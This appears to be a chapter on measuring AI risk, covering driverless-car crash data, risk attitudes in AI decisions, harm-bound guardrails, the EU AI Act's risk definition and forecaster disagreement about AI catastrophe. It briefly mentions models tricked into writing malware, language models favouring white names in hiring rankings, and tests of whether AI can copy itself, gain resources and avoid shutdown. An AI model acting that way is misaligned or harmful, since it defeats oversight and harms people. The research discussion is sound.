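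The choice of comparable roads and drivers matters more when someone applies the result elsewhere. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The average of these figures is a poor guide to a new city. Quartz (2026) describes the human drivers in Waymo's data as "traveling identical routes", but Waymo says only that its benchmarks are rates for surface streets, which is a looser match. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

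"Human drivers" is another reference class that someone has to choose. It includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a self-driving car can beat the average without beating a sober driver who is paying attention. In the insurance data, restricting the comparison to the newest human-driven cars, which brake automatically in an emergency, made little difference. The self-driving cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than the newest ones.

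Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for other companies. The IIHS researchers counted 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Cruise's managers could divide the 50 crashes by the miles their cars had driven, but a regulator with the same list of crashes could not calculate that rate unless the company disclosed its mileage.

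Waymo's fleet has driven almost the 275 million miles in RAND's example, but that does not complete the test. RAND's calculation is for a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's figure for the worst crashes combines deaths with serious injuries. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also a poor match, because it covers every kind of American road and includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. The formula also applies only if the car stays the same, and engineers keep changing the software. The records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in the cities they already serve, but much weaker evidence about deaths or about places where the cars have never driven.

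### Information and preferences

A self-driving car's crash record shows how often its decisions turn out badly, but not whether the system misjudged the probability of a crash or accepted too high a risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, relies on this distinction. AI systems gather and process information, and some also recommend or carry out decisions. She argues that the information should be free of preferences, and that people can generally check whether the facts are right. A decision under uncertainty always reflects a *risk attitude*, which is how much weight the decision-maker gives to large losses compared with their expected value. No single risk attitude is correct, so a system's attitude should match that of the person it decides for.

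In one of Paté-Cornell's cases, a woman has a mammogram and a biopsy. Both are negative, but the image is slightly blurred, and an AI system recommends surgery to make sure. She declines and is still free of cancer 25 years later. Paté-Cornell says the woman was less risk-averse than the system. But the woman also knew her own medical history, her family's history and a second doctor's opinion, so she might have refused even with the same risk attitude. Her good health does not show whether she or the system was right, because most people with a small chance of cancer turn out not to have it.

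The case also shows why Paté-Cornell wants designers to reveal the risk attitude in their software. A patient who sees only "surgery recommended" can't tell whether the system found a high probability of cancer or gave great weight to a low one. If it reported a probability of 1%, she could apply her own risk attitude.

Information and preferences are harder to separate in practice. Pate-Cornell (2023), in *Two different aspects of biases in the use of AI*, accepts that an AI system's treatment of information is not truly free of values, because someone chooses the data and what to focus on. Preferences can also enter through the way the system reports its answer. Suppose a car's camera software gives a 98% probability that an object in the road is a plastic bag and a 2% probability that it is a small animal. If it passes on only the label "plastic bag", it treats the 2% chance as negligible,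 and the braking software can't take that chance into account.

It can also be unclear whose risk attitude a system should have. For driverless cars, Paté-Cornell imagines a knob that lets a passenger set the level of risk aversion, and she notes that a passenger who chose a daring setting might be liable for a crash. A stronger objection is that pedestrians and other drivers share the danger but cannot set the knob. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask what limits designers should put on the attitudes that users may choose. They warn that an agent adjusted to a reckless user could endanger others, and that nobody might be accountable for the harm.

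### Putting a number on risk attitude

If U(x) is the utility of gaining *x* dollars, with losses as negative gains, Paté-Cornell measures risk attitude by

$$-\frac{U''(x)}{U'(x)}$$

U′ is the utility that one more dollar adds, and U″ is how quickly that amount changes as *x* grows. Every dollar adds the same utility for a *risk-neutral* person, so U″ and the ratio are both zero. If a person is risk-averse, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, so U″ is negative and the ratio is positive. Dividing by U′ removes the arbitrary units of utility.

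The simplest risk-averse case is exponential utility, U(x) = −e^(−x/T), for which the ratio is 1/T for every *x*. The constant T is the *risk tolerance*. Someone with a tolerance of $50,000 would be roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with an even chance of winning $50,000 or losing $25,000.

Suppose an agent manages money for a firm that faces a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and an insurer offers to take over the risk for $1,500. The expected loss is $1,000, so a risk-neutral agent refuses. With a tolerance of $50,000, the highest price *m* that the agent would pay is the one at which paying for certain has the same utility as keeping the risk:

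$$e^{m/50{,}000} = 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times e^{100{,}000/50{,}000} \approx 1.0639$$

$$m = 50{,}000 \times \ln 1.0639 \approx \$3{,}100$$

This agent buys the insurance, although both agents accept the same 1%. The price rises steeply when the tolerance is small compared with the loss.

| Risk tolerance | Highest price for removing the risk |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $1,000 |
| $500,000 | about $1,110 |
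| $100,000 | about $1,700 |
| $50,000 | about $3,100 |
| $25,000 | about $10,700 |

An outsider who sees only that an agent would pay $3,100 to remove a 1% chance of losing $100,000 can't tell whether the agent is cautious or misinformed. A risk-neutral agent that put the probability at 3.1% would pay the same. If the possible loss is only $1,000, the cautious agent will pay about $10, because almost everyone should be nearly risk-neutral about small sums, while the misinformed agent will pay $31. An assessor who wants to find the fault therefore has to watch decisions with different amounts at stake.

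The invoice agent needs a risk attitude as well. Suppose it can send a doubtful €20,000 invoice to a clerk, whose check costs €12. A risk-neutral agent should send the invoice if the probability of forgery exceeds 0.0006. An agent with a risk tolerance of €10,000 should send it if the probability exceeds about 0.0002. If the company lowers the tolerance after Ruth's tests, the agent will send more invoices to the clerk and pay fewer forged ones, so her estimate will be for a setting the company no longer uses. Ruth should therefore include the agent's risk attitude in her background information, K.

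### How cautious are language models?

Any risk attitude a language model has comes from its training rather than from an explicit setting, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, as Ellsberg did with his colleagues. Researchers gave 50 language models behavioural tasks and found that the models had stable risk attitudes but differed considerably from one another. A company that replaces the model inside its invoice agent may therefore change how much risk the agent takes, even if the instructions stay the same.

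The same researchers found that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest made it more risk-averse. A 10% increase in their measure of ethics reduced the model's appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and the caution persisted when they tried to change it with prompts. This is a problem for Paté-Cornell's remedy, because a user can't align a model's risk attitude with her own just by telling it to be bolder.

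The training also affected the models' economic forecasts. Paté-Cornell separates information from preferences, and a forecast is information, so a change in preferences should not alter it. If training for caution makes a model's forecasts more pessimistic, a manager who reads them and then applies her own risk aversion will count caution twice. Choices in an experiment may also be a poor predictor of what an agent does with a company's money, because nobody states the odds when it handles that money and the model has to estimate them itself.

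### A cautious bound on harm

Engineers can also build caution into a system's estimate of its own risk. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes robots that consult a model of risk as they work. The model sorts the situations a robot can be in into safe, dangerous and unclassified. The designer can let the robot enter an unclassified situation until something shows that it is dangerous, or keep the robot out until something shows that it is safe. Gleirscher chooses the first option because the second can rule out every situation at the start. His framework is mainly qualitative, so it identifies dangers without necessarily giving their probabilities.

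The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have proposed a numerical safeguard. Before an AI system acts, it would estimate an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the bound were too high. The system would not average over all its hypotheses about the world. It would look for a hypothesis that is pessimistic but still plausible given the data. In a simplified version, with ε as the lowest probability at which a hypothesis *h* still counts as plausible, the bound is

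$$B = \max_{h:\; P(h \mid K) \ge \varepsilon} P(\text{harm} \mid h, K)$$

Suppose the invoice agent calculates this bound with Ruth's two hypotheses. She gave a 5% chance that live invoices differ from the test invoices, which would raise the probability of a wrongful payment from 0.001 to 0.30. With ε at 0.1%, both hypotheses are plausible and the bound is 0.30. This is above the company's limit of 0.002, so the guardrail blocks the payment.

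After a clerk has checked ten payments and found them correct, Ruth's average is under the limit, but the bound is still 0.30. After twelve, the probability of a mismatch drops below the cut-off and the bound falls straight to 0.001. As with the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, the result depends on which hypotheses count as plausible. A company that finds the guardrail inconvenient can raise the cut-off, ε, to 10% and let the agent start work immediately.

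The cut-off provides a guarantee that a simple worst case lacks. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, the real probability of harm can't exceed the bound. If a mismatch really exists, misleading data could still push its probability below ε and so remove it from the set, but the chance that this ever happens is at most ε divided by its starting probability. Here that is 0.1% divided by 5%, or 2%.

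This guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis was in the set from the start. If nobody has thought of scanned invoices, the agent has only the first hypothesis, and its bound stays at 0.001 however many scans arrive. This is the completeness problem again, but it now occurs inside the machine, where assessors may not notice it. The guarantee also weakens as the starting probability of the true hypothesis falls. If Ruth had put the chance of a mismatch at 0.2% instead of 5%, the limit on the chance of wrongly dismissing it would be 50%. If she had put it below 0.1%, the bound would have ignored it from the start. The designer still has to choose a prior, and two reasonable choices can be far apart, as Ruth's and Clara's were.

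The system must also estimate these probabilities accurately, which is difficult for any hypothesis more complex than "the invoices match the test". If the same model proposes a payment and estimates its chance of harm, one misread invoice can make both the proposal and the estimate wrong, like a common-cause failure in a reactor. A separate estimator with different training data would make this less likely, but the assessor would then have to judge the estimator as well as the agent.

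## The European AI Act's definition of risk and its critics, 2021 to 2026

The company with the invoice agent could set its own limit of 0.002 and choose whose estimate to use. A law that regulates AI by risk applies to thousands of companies, many of which would prefer a low estimate, so its definition of risk matters more. The European Commission proposed such a law, the AI Act, in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as large language models, by their capabilities.

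### A definition from product safety

Under Article 3(2) of the Act, risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) traces this definition to amendments of June 2023.

The AI Act's definition of risk is almost identical to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide from 2014 for people who write safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes the guide as the root of many product safety standards. The definition suits a product such as a lift, because the harm is usually an injury, the maker knows what the lift is for, and there are records of past accidents. The Act also applies it to fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

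The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Like the Act, NIST defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. But NIST adapted its definition from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and so allows for good consequences as well as bad ones. NIST's definition can therefore include the €12 of staff time that the invoice agent saves on each invoice, while the Act's definition includes only the harm. EU lawmakers considered benefits elsewhere in the Act, for example by exempting medical and safety uses from the ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work.

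Neither definition mentions the background information, K, behind a probability, which Aven and his colleagues had been trying to include since 2009.

### Where the size of a risk matters

The Act bans some uses of AI and lists others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. It leaves most of the rest alone, and it doesn't require anyone to calculate the risk of most AI systems. Paying invoices is neither a banned nor a listed use, so Ruth's and Daniel's figures would not change the invoice agent's classification.

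The size of a risk matters mainly for high-risk systems. A system for a listed use can be left out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm. If it stays in, its provider has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Commission also has to compare risks when it adds a use to the list.

The provider assesses its own system, under the supervision of national authorities, so the probability will usually depend on the provider's K. Article 9 limits this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones. If a careful company would have asked Daniel, a provider arguably can't lower its risk by not asking him.

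Providers can still choose how to interpret the definition. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of probability or severity gives the lowest risk.

### One chance in a million

Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to illustrate the problem. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of days like this one, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. In the second case, it is almost certain to rain at some point.

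A probability of harm from an AI system can be just as ambiguous. Suppose that a chatbot harms someone in one of every million interactions, and that people have 10 million interactions with it each year. The probability that a particular interaction causes harm is one in a million. If the interactions are independent, the probability of at least one harm during the year is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-10} \approx 0.99995$$

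If 100,000 people each use the chatbot 100 times a year, the provider can truthfully report a one-in-a-million probability of harm per use, and a critic can truthfully report a 99.995% probability of at least one harm that year. A user can say that her own chance of harm is about 1 in 10,000 a year.

Harm during the year is almost certain only if one in a million is a known frequency. Suppose instead that an assessor sees a 1% chance of a flaw that would harm someone in one of every 10,000 interactions, and believes that the chatbot is otherwise harmless. Her probability of harm in the next interaction is 0.01 × 0.0001, which is again one in a million. But her probability of any harm during the year is only about 1%, because she believes the chatbot can cause harm only if the flaw exists.

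| | Known frequency of one in a million | 1% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A particular interaction causes harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A user with 100 interactions comes to harm | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| At least one harm during the year | 99.995% | about 1% |
| Expected number of harms in the year | 10 | 10 |
| Number of harms if things go badly | perhaps 20 | about 1,000 |

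An authority that receives only the figure for one interaction can't tell these cases apart, though it might respond to them differently. In the first case it can expect about ten complaints a year, while in the second it should look for the flaw before release.

The choice of event can also produce the wrong total when someone combines probability with severity. If each harm costs €5,000, ten harms cost €50,000. Multiplying the 99.995% probability of at least one harm by €5,000 gives only about €5,000, because it ignores the other nine harms.

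An authority deciding where to send inspectors needs a yearly figure for risk, but a person deciding whether to use a tool needs the figure for one use. The two figures can rank systems differently. Suppose a specialist tool harms someone in one of every 1,000 uses, and people use it only 1,000 times a year. Its probability of causing some harm in a year is about 63%, which is lower than the chatbot's, although each use is 1,000 times as dangerous.

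Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would take little extra work here, because a provider that knows the number of users and interactions can calculate most of the figures from one another. The provider would also have to state whether it treats the harms as independent or expects them to come from a common flaw.

### Which end of the range?

Test results usually support a range of frequencies, and the Act's definition does not determine which part of the range a provider should use. An assessor can use the top of the range out of caution or the bottom to avoid unnecessary regulation.

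If a provider tests its chatbot in 1,000 conversations and finds no harm, the observed frequency is zero, Ruth's method gives a probability of about 0.001, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.003. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a *frequentist*, who bases probabilities on observed frequencies, might report zero, but few frequentist statisticians would report only that. RAND's calculation for driverless cars, which was also frequentist, used a record with no deaths to set an upper limit on the death rate.

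The choice also affects how much testing a provider has reason to do.

| Clean tests | Lower limit | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | about 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0 | about 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0 | about 0.0003 |

If an authority uses the lower limit, further testing can only hurt the provider, because it may reveal a harm and can't lower a figure that is already zero. With the upper limit, the provider can improve its figure by testing more, which is a good reason to use that limit when providers assess themselves. However, a provider would need about three million tests without a harm to support a frequency of one in a million, and a small company may not be able to afford them.

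### What "combination" means

An assessor needs a way to express severity before combining it with probability. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission said it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Courts sometimes do so for individuals. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to another country.

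Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms where it is inappropriate to value them in money. Rankings are easier to agree on, but an assessor can't meaningfully multiply them by probabilities. If she scores a moderate harm as 2 and a serious harm as 3, a 20% chance of the moderate harm scores 0.4 and a 10% chance of the serious harm scores 0.3. If she scores the serious harm as 10 instead, the ranking of the harms stays the same, but the second risk scores 1.0 and becomes the larger one.

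Probability and severity can be combined in ways other than multiplication. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an authority first judges how severe a harm would be and considers its probability only if the harm is serious enough. They cite the Act's ban on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, which has some exceptions but applies regardless of the probability of harm.

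That example is weaker than it looks, because multiplying probability by severity could also justify the ban. If being scanned is itself an interference with privacy, it happens to nearly everyone who walks past the camera, so its probability is close to 1.

A severity-first approach saves work because nobody has to estimate probabilities for systems that could do only minor harm. But it can miss harms that are slight but very common. Gasiola and colleagues themselves give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health a little. To catch such harms, an authority would have to add them up before judging their severity.

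### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Zanotti and colleagues think the Act's definition is not enough for assessing and reducing AI risks. They borrow a finer division from research on natural disasters, which separates the hazard, such as a volcano, from exposure and vulnerability. *Exposure* is the people and property the hazard could harm, and *vulnerability* is how easily it would harm them. A volcano near a town poses no risk to the town's people if they have all moved away, even though the hazard is the same.

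They apply the division to different kinds of AI. For a system that controls road traffic, the hazard is the main concern because a failure could kill people. A system that recommends videos may do little harm to any one person but reaches a huge number, so exposure matters most. A robot that keeps older people company may have few users and make mostly social mistakes, but its users may be unusually vulnerable.

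The division helps people find ways to reduce a risk. The company with the invoice agent could reduce the hazard by preventing the agent from paying new bank accounts. It could reduce its exposure by keeping less money in the account the agent uses, and its vulnerability by arranging with the bank to recall payments within a day. None of these changes requires a better estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes. Zanotti and colleagues present their analysis as an addition to the definition, not a replacement.

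### Can anyone quantify the risk of general-purpose AI?

In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue that general-purpose AI creates uncertainty that assessors can't meaningfully quantify. Assessing a risk requires knowing what could go wrong, who could be affected and how vulnerable they are. People can use a general-purpose model for tasks its developers never considered, so an assessor can't list everything that could go wrong, and therefore can't identify everyone exposed or judge their vulnerability. The technology is also new, so there are few records to learn from.

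Zanotti and colleagues call this *severe uncertainty*. They accept that imprecise probabilities work in milder cases but describe severe uncertainty as "hardly quantifiable". Knight took a similar view of the manufacturer whose situation is too unlike any other for counting cases to help.

One of their examples doesn't support the argument well. They can foresee that someone will trick a model into writing malicious software, but they see no clear way to assign this a probability before the model is widely available. Yet if a model has 10 million users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a year, at least one success is almost certain. An assessor would find it harder to estimate severity, meaning how much damage the software would do beyond what criminals could have done without the model, but she could at least give a range.

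The argument is stronger for uses that nobody has thought of, which is the completeness problem again. As with nuclear accidents, an assessor could fix her list of uses when a model is released and later count the uses it missed. But if the next model can do many new things, the earlier one is a poor reference class for it. Zanotti and colleagues are right that no record supports a precise figure for the total risk of every possible use, but an assessor may still be able to quantify particular harms.

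They were also writing within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Companies that run such systems have since had much longer to collect records of use, which outsiders usually can't see. Touzet and colleagues list this unequal access to information as one cause of uncertainty about AI, along with scarce historical data and the difficulty of explaining how models work. The uncertainty may therefore be severe for a regulator but less so for the provider.

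Zanotti and colleagues suggest precautions that don't require a numerical estimate of risk, such as restricting the use of language models for medical diagnosis or releasing a system to a limited group first. Kalra recommended small pilot schemes for self-driving cars for similar reasons. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that a small trial may miss problems that arise only when millions of people use a system.

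EU policy treats the risks of general-purpose AI as open to analysis. Its code of practice calls on providers of general-purpose AI to model *systemic risks*, the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Testing a model's capabilities is only part of that work. Touzet and colleagues point out that capabilities are sources of risk and that a capability score doesn't measure the likelihood or size of the harm.

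### Reporting what a fairness test leaves unknown

The Act's high-risk rules cover unfair hiring, among other harms. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers who test AI systems for fairness use Aven and Renn's definition of risk and report the strength of their knowledge.

One analysis of 21 fairness measures used in studies of hiring software classifies 20 as measures of how severe the unfairness is and only one as a probability. It also reports that 21 of 28 sets of results gave single figures without indicating how much they might vary.

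Wilson and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified job candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. For one model, they calculated the rates at which Black men and white men reached the top 50, and divided the lower rate by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination. The ratio averaged 0.76 and was below 0.8 in 55% of the rankings. It was below 0.67, a threshold they based on statistical significance, in 21%.

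The experiment had so much data that the 95% interval around the 55% figure was only about 54% to 57%. Wilson and colleagues still rate the knowledge of how often the model would discriminate in real hiring as weak, partly because the experiment did not include the people who would normally review the rankings. Ruth's invoice tests had the same weakness.

Wilson and colleagues also combine the results from both thresholds into an imprecise probability of about 20% to 57%. This is less convincing, because most of the range's width comes from using two definitions of discrimination. A court could remove most of that width by choosing one definition, but more data about the model wouldn't narrow the range.

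Neither percentage separates bias from chance. If an employer picked 50 people at random from 80 Black men and 80 white men, the ratio would fall below 0.8 almost 40% of the time, so some of the 55% could be due to chance. However, the original study found a statistically significant preference for white names in 85% of its tests, which is separate evidence of bias.

Wilson and colleagues suggest summarising such results on an "AI Risk Report Card" that gives the severity, variability and strength of knowledge. Their sample card rates the model "very high risk" on the basis of moderate harm and high uncertainty. Combining the two in one rating can hide whether a system needs repair or only more research, as can moving a weakly supported risk up a category. Wilson and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether the card is useful.

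### The case for a short definition

Courts and companies have practical reasons to prefer the Act's short definition. Product-safety staff already know it, and a judge can apply it by asking how likely a harm was and how bad it would have been. Even Zanotti and colleagues call this approach to risk simple and easily applicable. If the definition included strength of knowledge, a company's legal duties could depend on whether an assessor rated its data "moderate" or "weak", and experts disagree about such grades.

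A regulator could require providers to report background knowledge (K) without changing the definition of risk in Article 3(2). It could ask them to give the probability of harm per use and per year, use the upper end of the range, and list the assumptions that would change the result if they were wrong. These rules would fill most of the gaps that Gasiola and colleagues identify.

The Commission has been slow to provide such rules. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in its work from the 2021 impact assessment to its guidelines of 2025. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines were originally due by 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026). The draft's general principles explain how to classify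 a system by its intended purpose but contain no method for measuring risk. A general-purpose system may count as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission plans further guidelines on what providers of high-risk systems must do. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The report covers who at a company should manage systemic risks, but not how to measure them.

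There is still time to settle a method before the high-risk rules apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk obligations because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The dates are fixed even if the standards are late again. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly, so providers that update their systems every few weeks will need to know which changes count as significant.

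## Why forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree, 2022 to 2026

A company assessing its own AI system and an outside critic have different information, and sharing it might bring their estimates closer. Researchers have tested whether sharing information has this effect on estimates of the largest risk attributed to AI, the death of most or all of humanity. In one study, the worried forecasters' median probability was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times after eight weeks of argument.

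### When people cannot agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people don't show each other any evidence.

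Suppose Ruth and Daniel both start with a 50% probability that a new invoice agent has a flaw. Each runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Ruth's test indicates a flaw, so her probability rises to 80%. Daniel's indicates no flaw, so his falls to 20%. When they tell each other their new probabilities, each can work out the other's test result. The two results cancel out, and both return to 50%.

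People can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose the agent fails only if two switches are in different positions, and Ruth has seen one switch and Daniel the other. Each gives failure a probability of 1/2 and learns nothing from hearing the other's 1/2. They could settle the question by telling each other what they saw, but their matching estimates give them no reason to.

People who start from different priors may still disagree after sharing all their evidence. If Daniel had started at 1% because he thinks flaws are rare, the two test results would still cancel out, leaving him at 1% and Ruth at 50%. Jaynes would have to say that one of them is irrational or relying on an unstated assumption.

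Forecasters rarely meet Aumann's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, an article about groups in which any member can act alone, calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. It adds that whatever makes data hard to share can also keep people's honest probabilities from becoming common knowledge. Aumann's proof also needs each person to know that the other updates by Bayes' theorem and has learned nothing false. Without that knowledge, a sceptic who hears a colleague put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% can take the figure as a sign of evidence she lacks or of bad reasoning, and only the first gives her a reason to change her own estimate.

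### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on these threats and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better.

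In 2022, the organisers had no way to reward forecasters for being right about 2100, so for the long-run questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. The method assumes that the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to think hard about the question oneself.

The table gives the forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from AI by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors (Alexander, *The Extinction Tournament*, 2023).

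| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, median | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI, median | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction, middle half of the group | about 0 to 1% | 0.25% to 12% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the paper, this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians patiently sifting evidence, but is less so if they were people with limited rationality looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

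That explanation may be right, but the failure to converge is weak evidence for it. Perfect Bayesians with different priors would also have kept disagreeing if the arguments they exchanged were weak or already familiar. The two groups did have different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which ranks AI among the greatest dangers, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

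### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the worried group.

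The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every participant forecast the probability that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

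| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change in the forecasts had little to do with the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the public and political response to AI that spring, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and governments were beginning to react. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, one corrected a typing error, and four lowered their forecasts.

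Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. Collaborations between opponents often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their critics, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

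Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change what people believe about 2100. The two groups and the organisers proposed about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

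A numerical example shows why answering a question that matters to both sides can reduce their disagreement so little. Suppose a worried forecaster and a sceptic plan to respond to METR's findings as follows.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 points |
| If METR does not find them | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

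A person's two later figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average out to her present figure. Otherwise she should change it now. The worried forecaster must therefore think that METR has a 60% chance of finding the abilities, and the sceptic must think that it has a 10% chance:

$$0.6 \times 35\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 25\% \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 5.5\% + 0.9 \times 0.5\% = 1\%$$

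The sceptic expects the gap to average 11.5 points after the answer is known, and the worried forecaster expects it to average 21.5. Each expects most of the change to come from the other. If both gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 24 points, as long as the worried forecaster's figure remained higher. So they can both expect a question to narrow the gap only if they already disagree about its answer. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about extinction.

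### What remained in dispute

Both sides thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

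The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% probability to very bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about speed, though not all of it concerns extinction in the strict sense. The median probabilities for the death of more than 60% of humanity before 2100 were still 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the worried group.

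Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups could not settle which of these reference classes was right by exchanging facts about AI. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

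A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this last difference comes from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point to a historical record with no such catastrophe, while anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever people's reasons for making them.

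Many participants said they would change their forecasts if their peers did. The organisers think this is mostly because a colleague's change of mind would be a sign of new evidence. Aumann's argument requires people to learn in this way from their opponents as well. The sceptics hardly changed their forecasts when they heard that thoughtful people put the risk at 25%, so they must have treated that figure mainly as information about the people who gave it.

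### Forecasts that have come due

Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions about the near future had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

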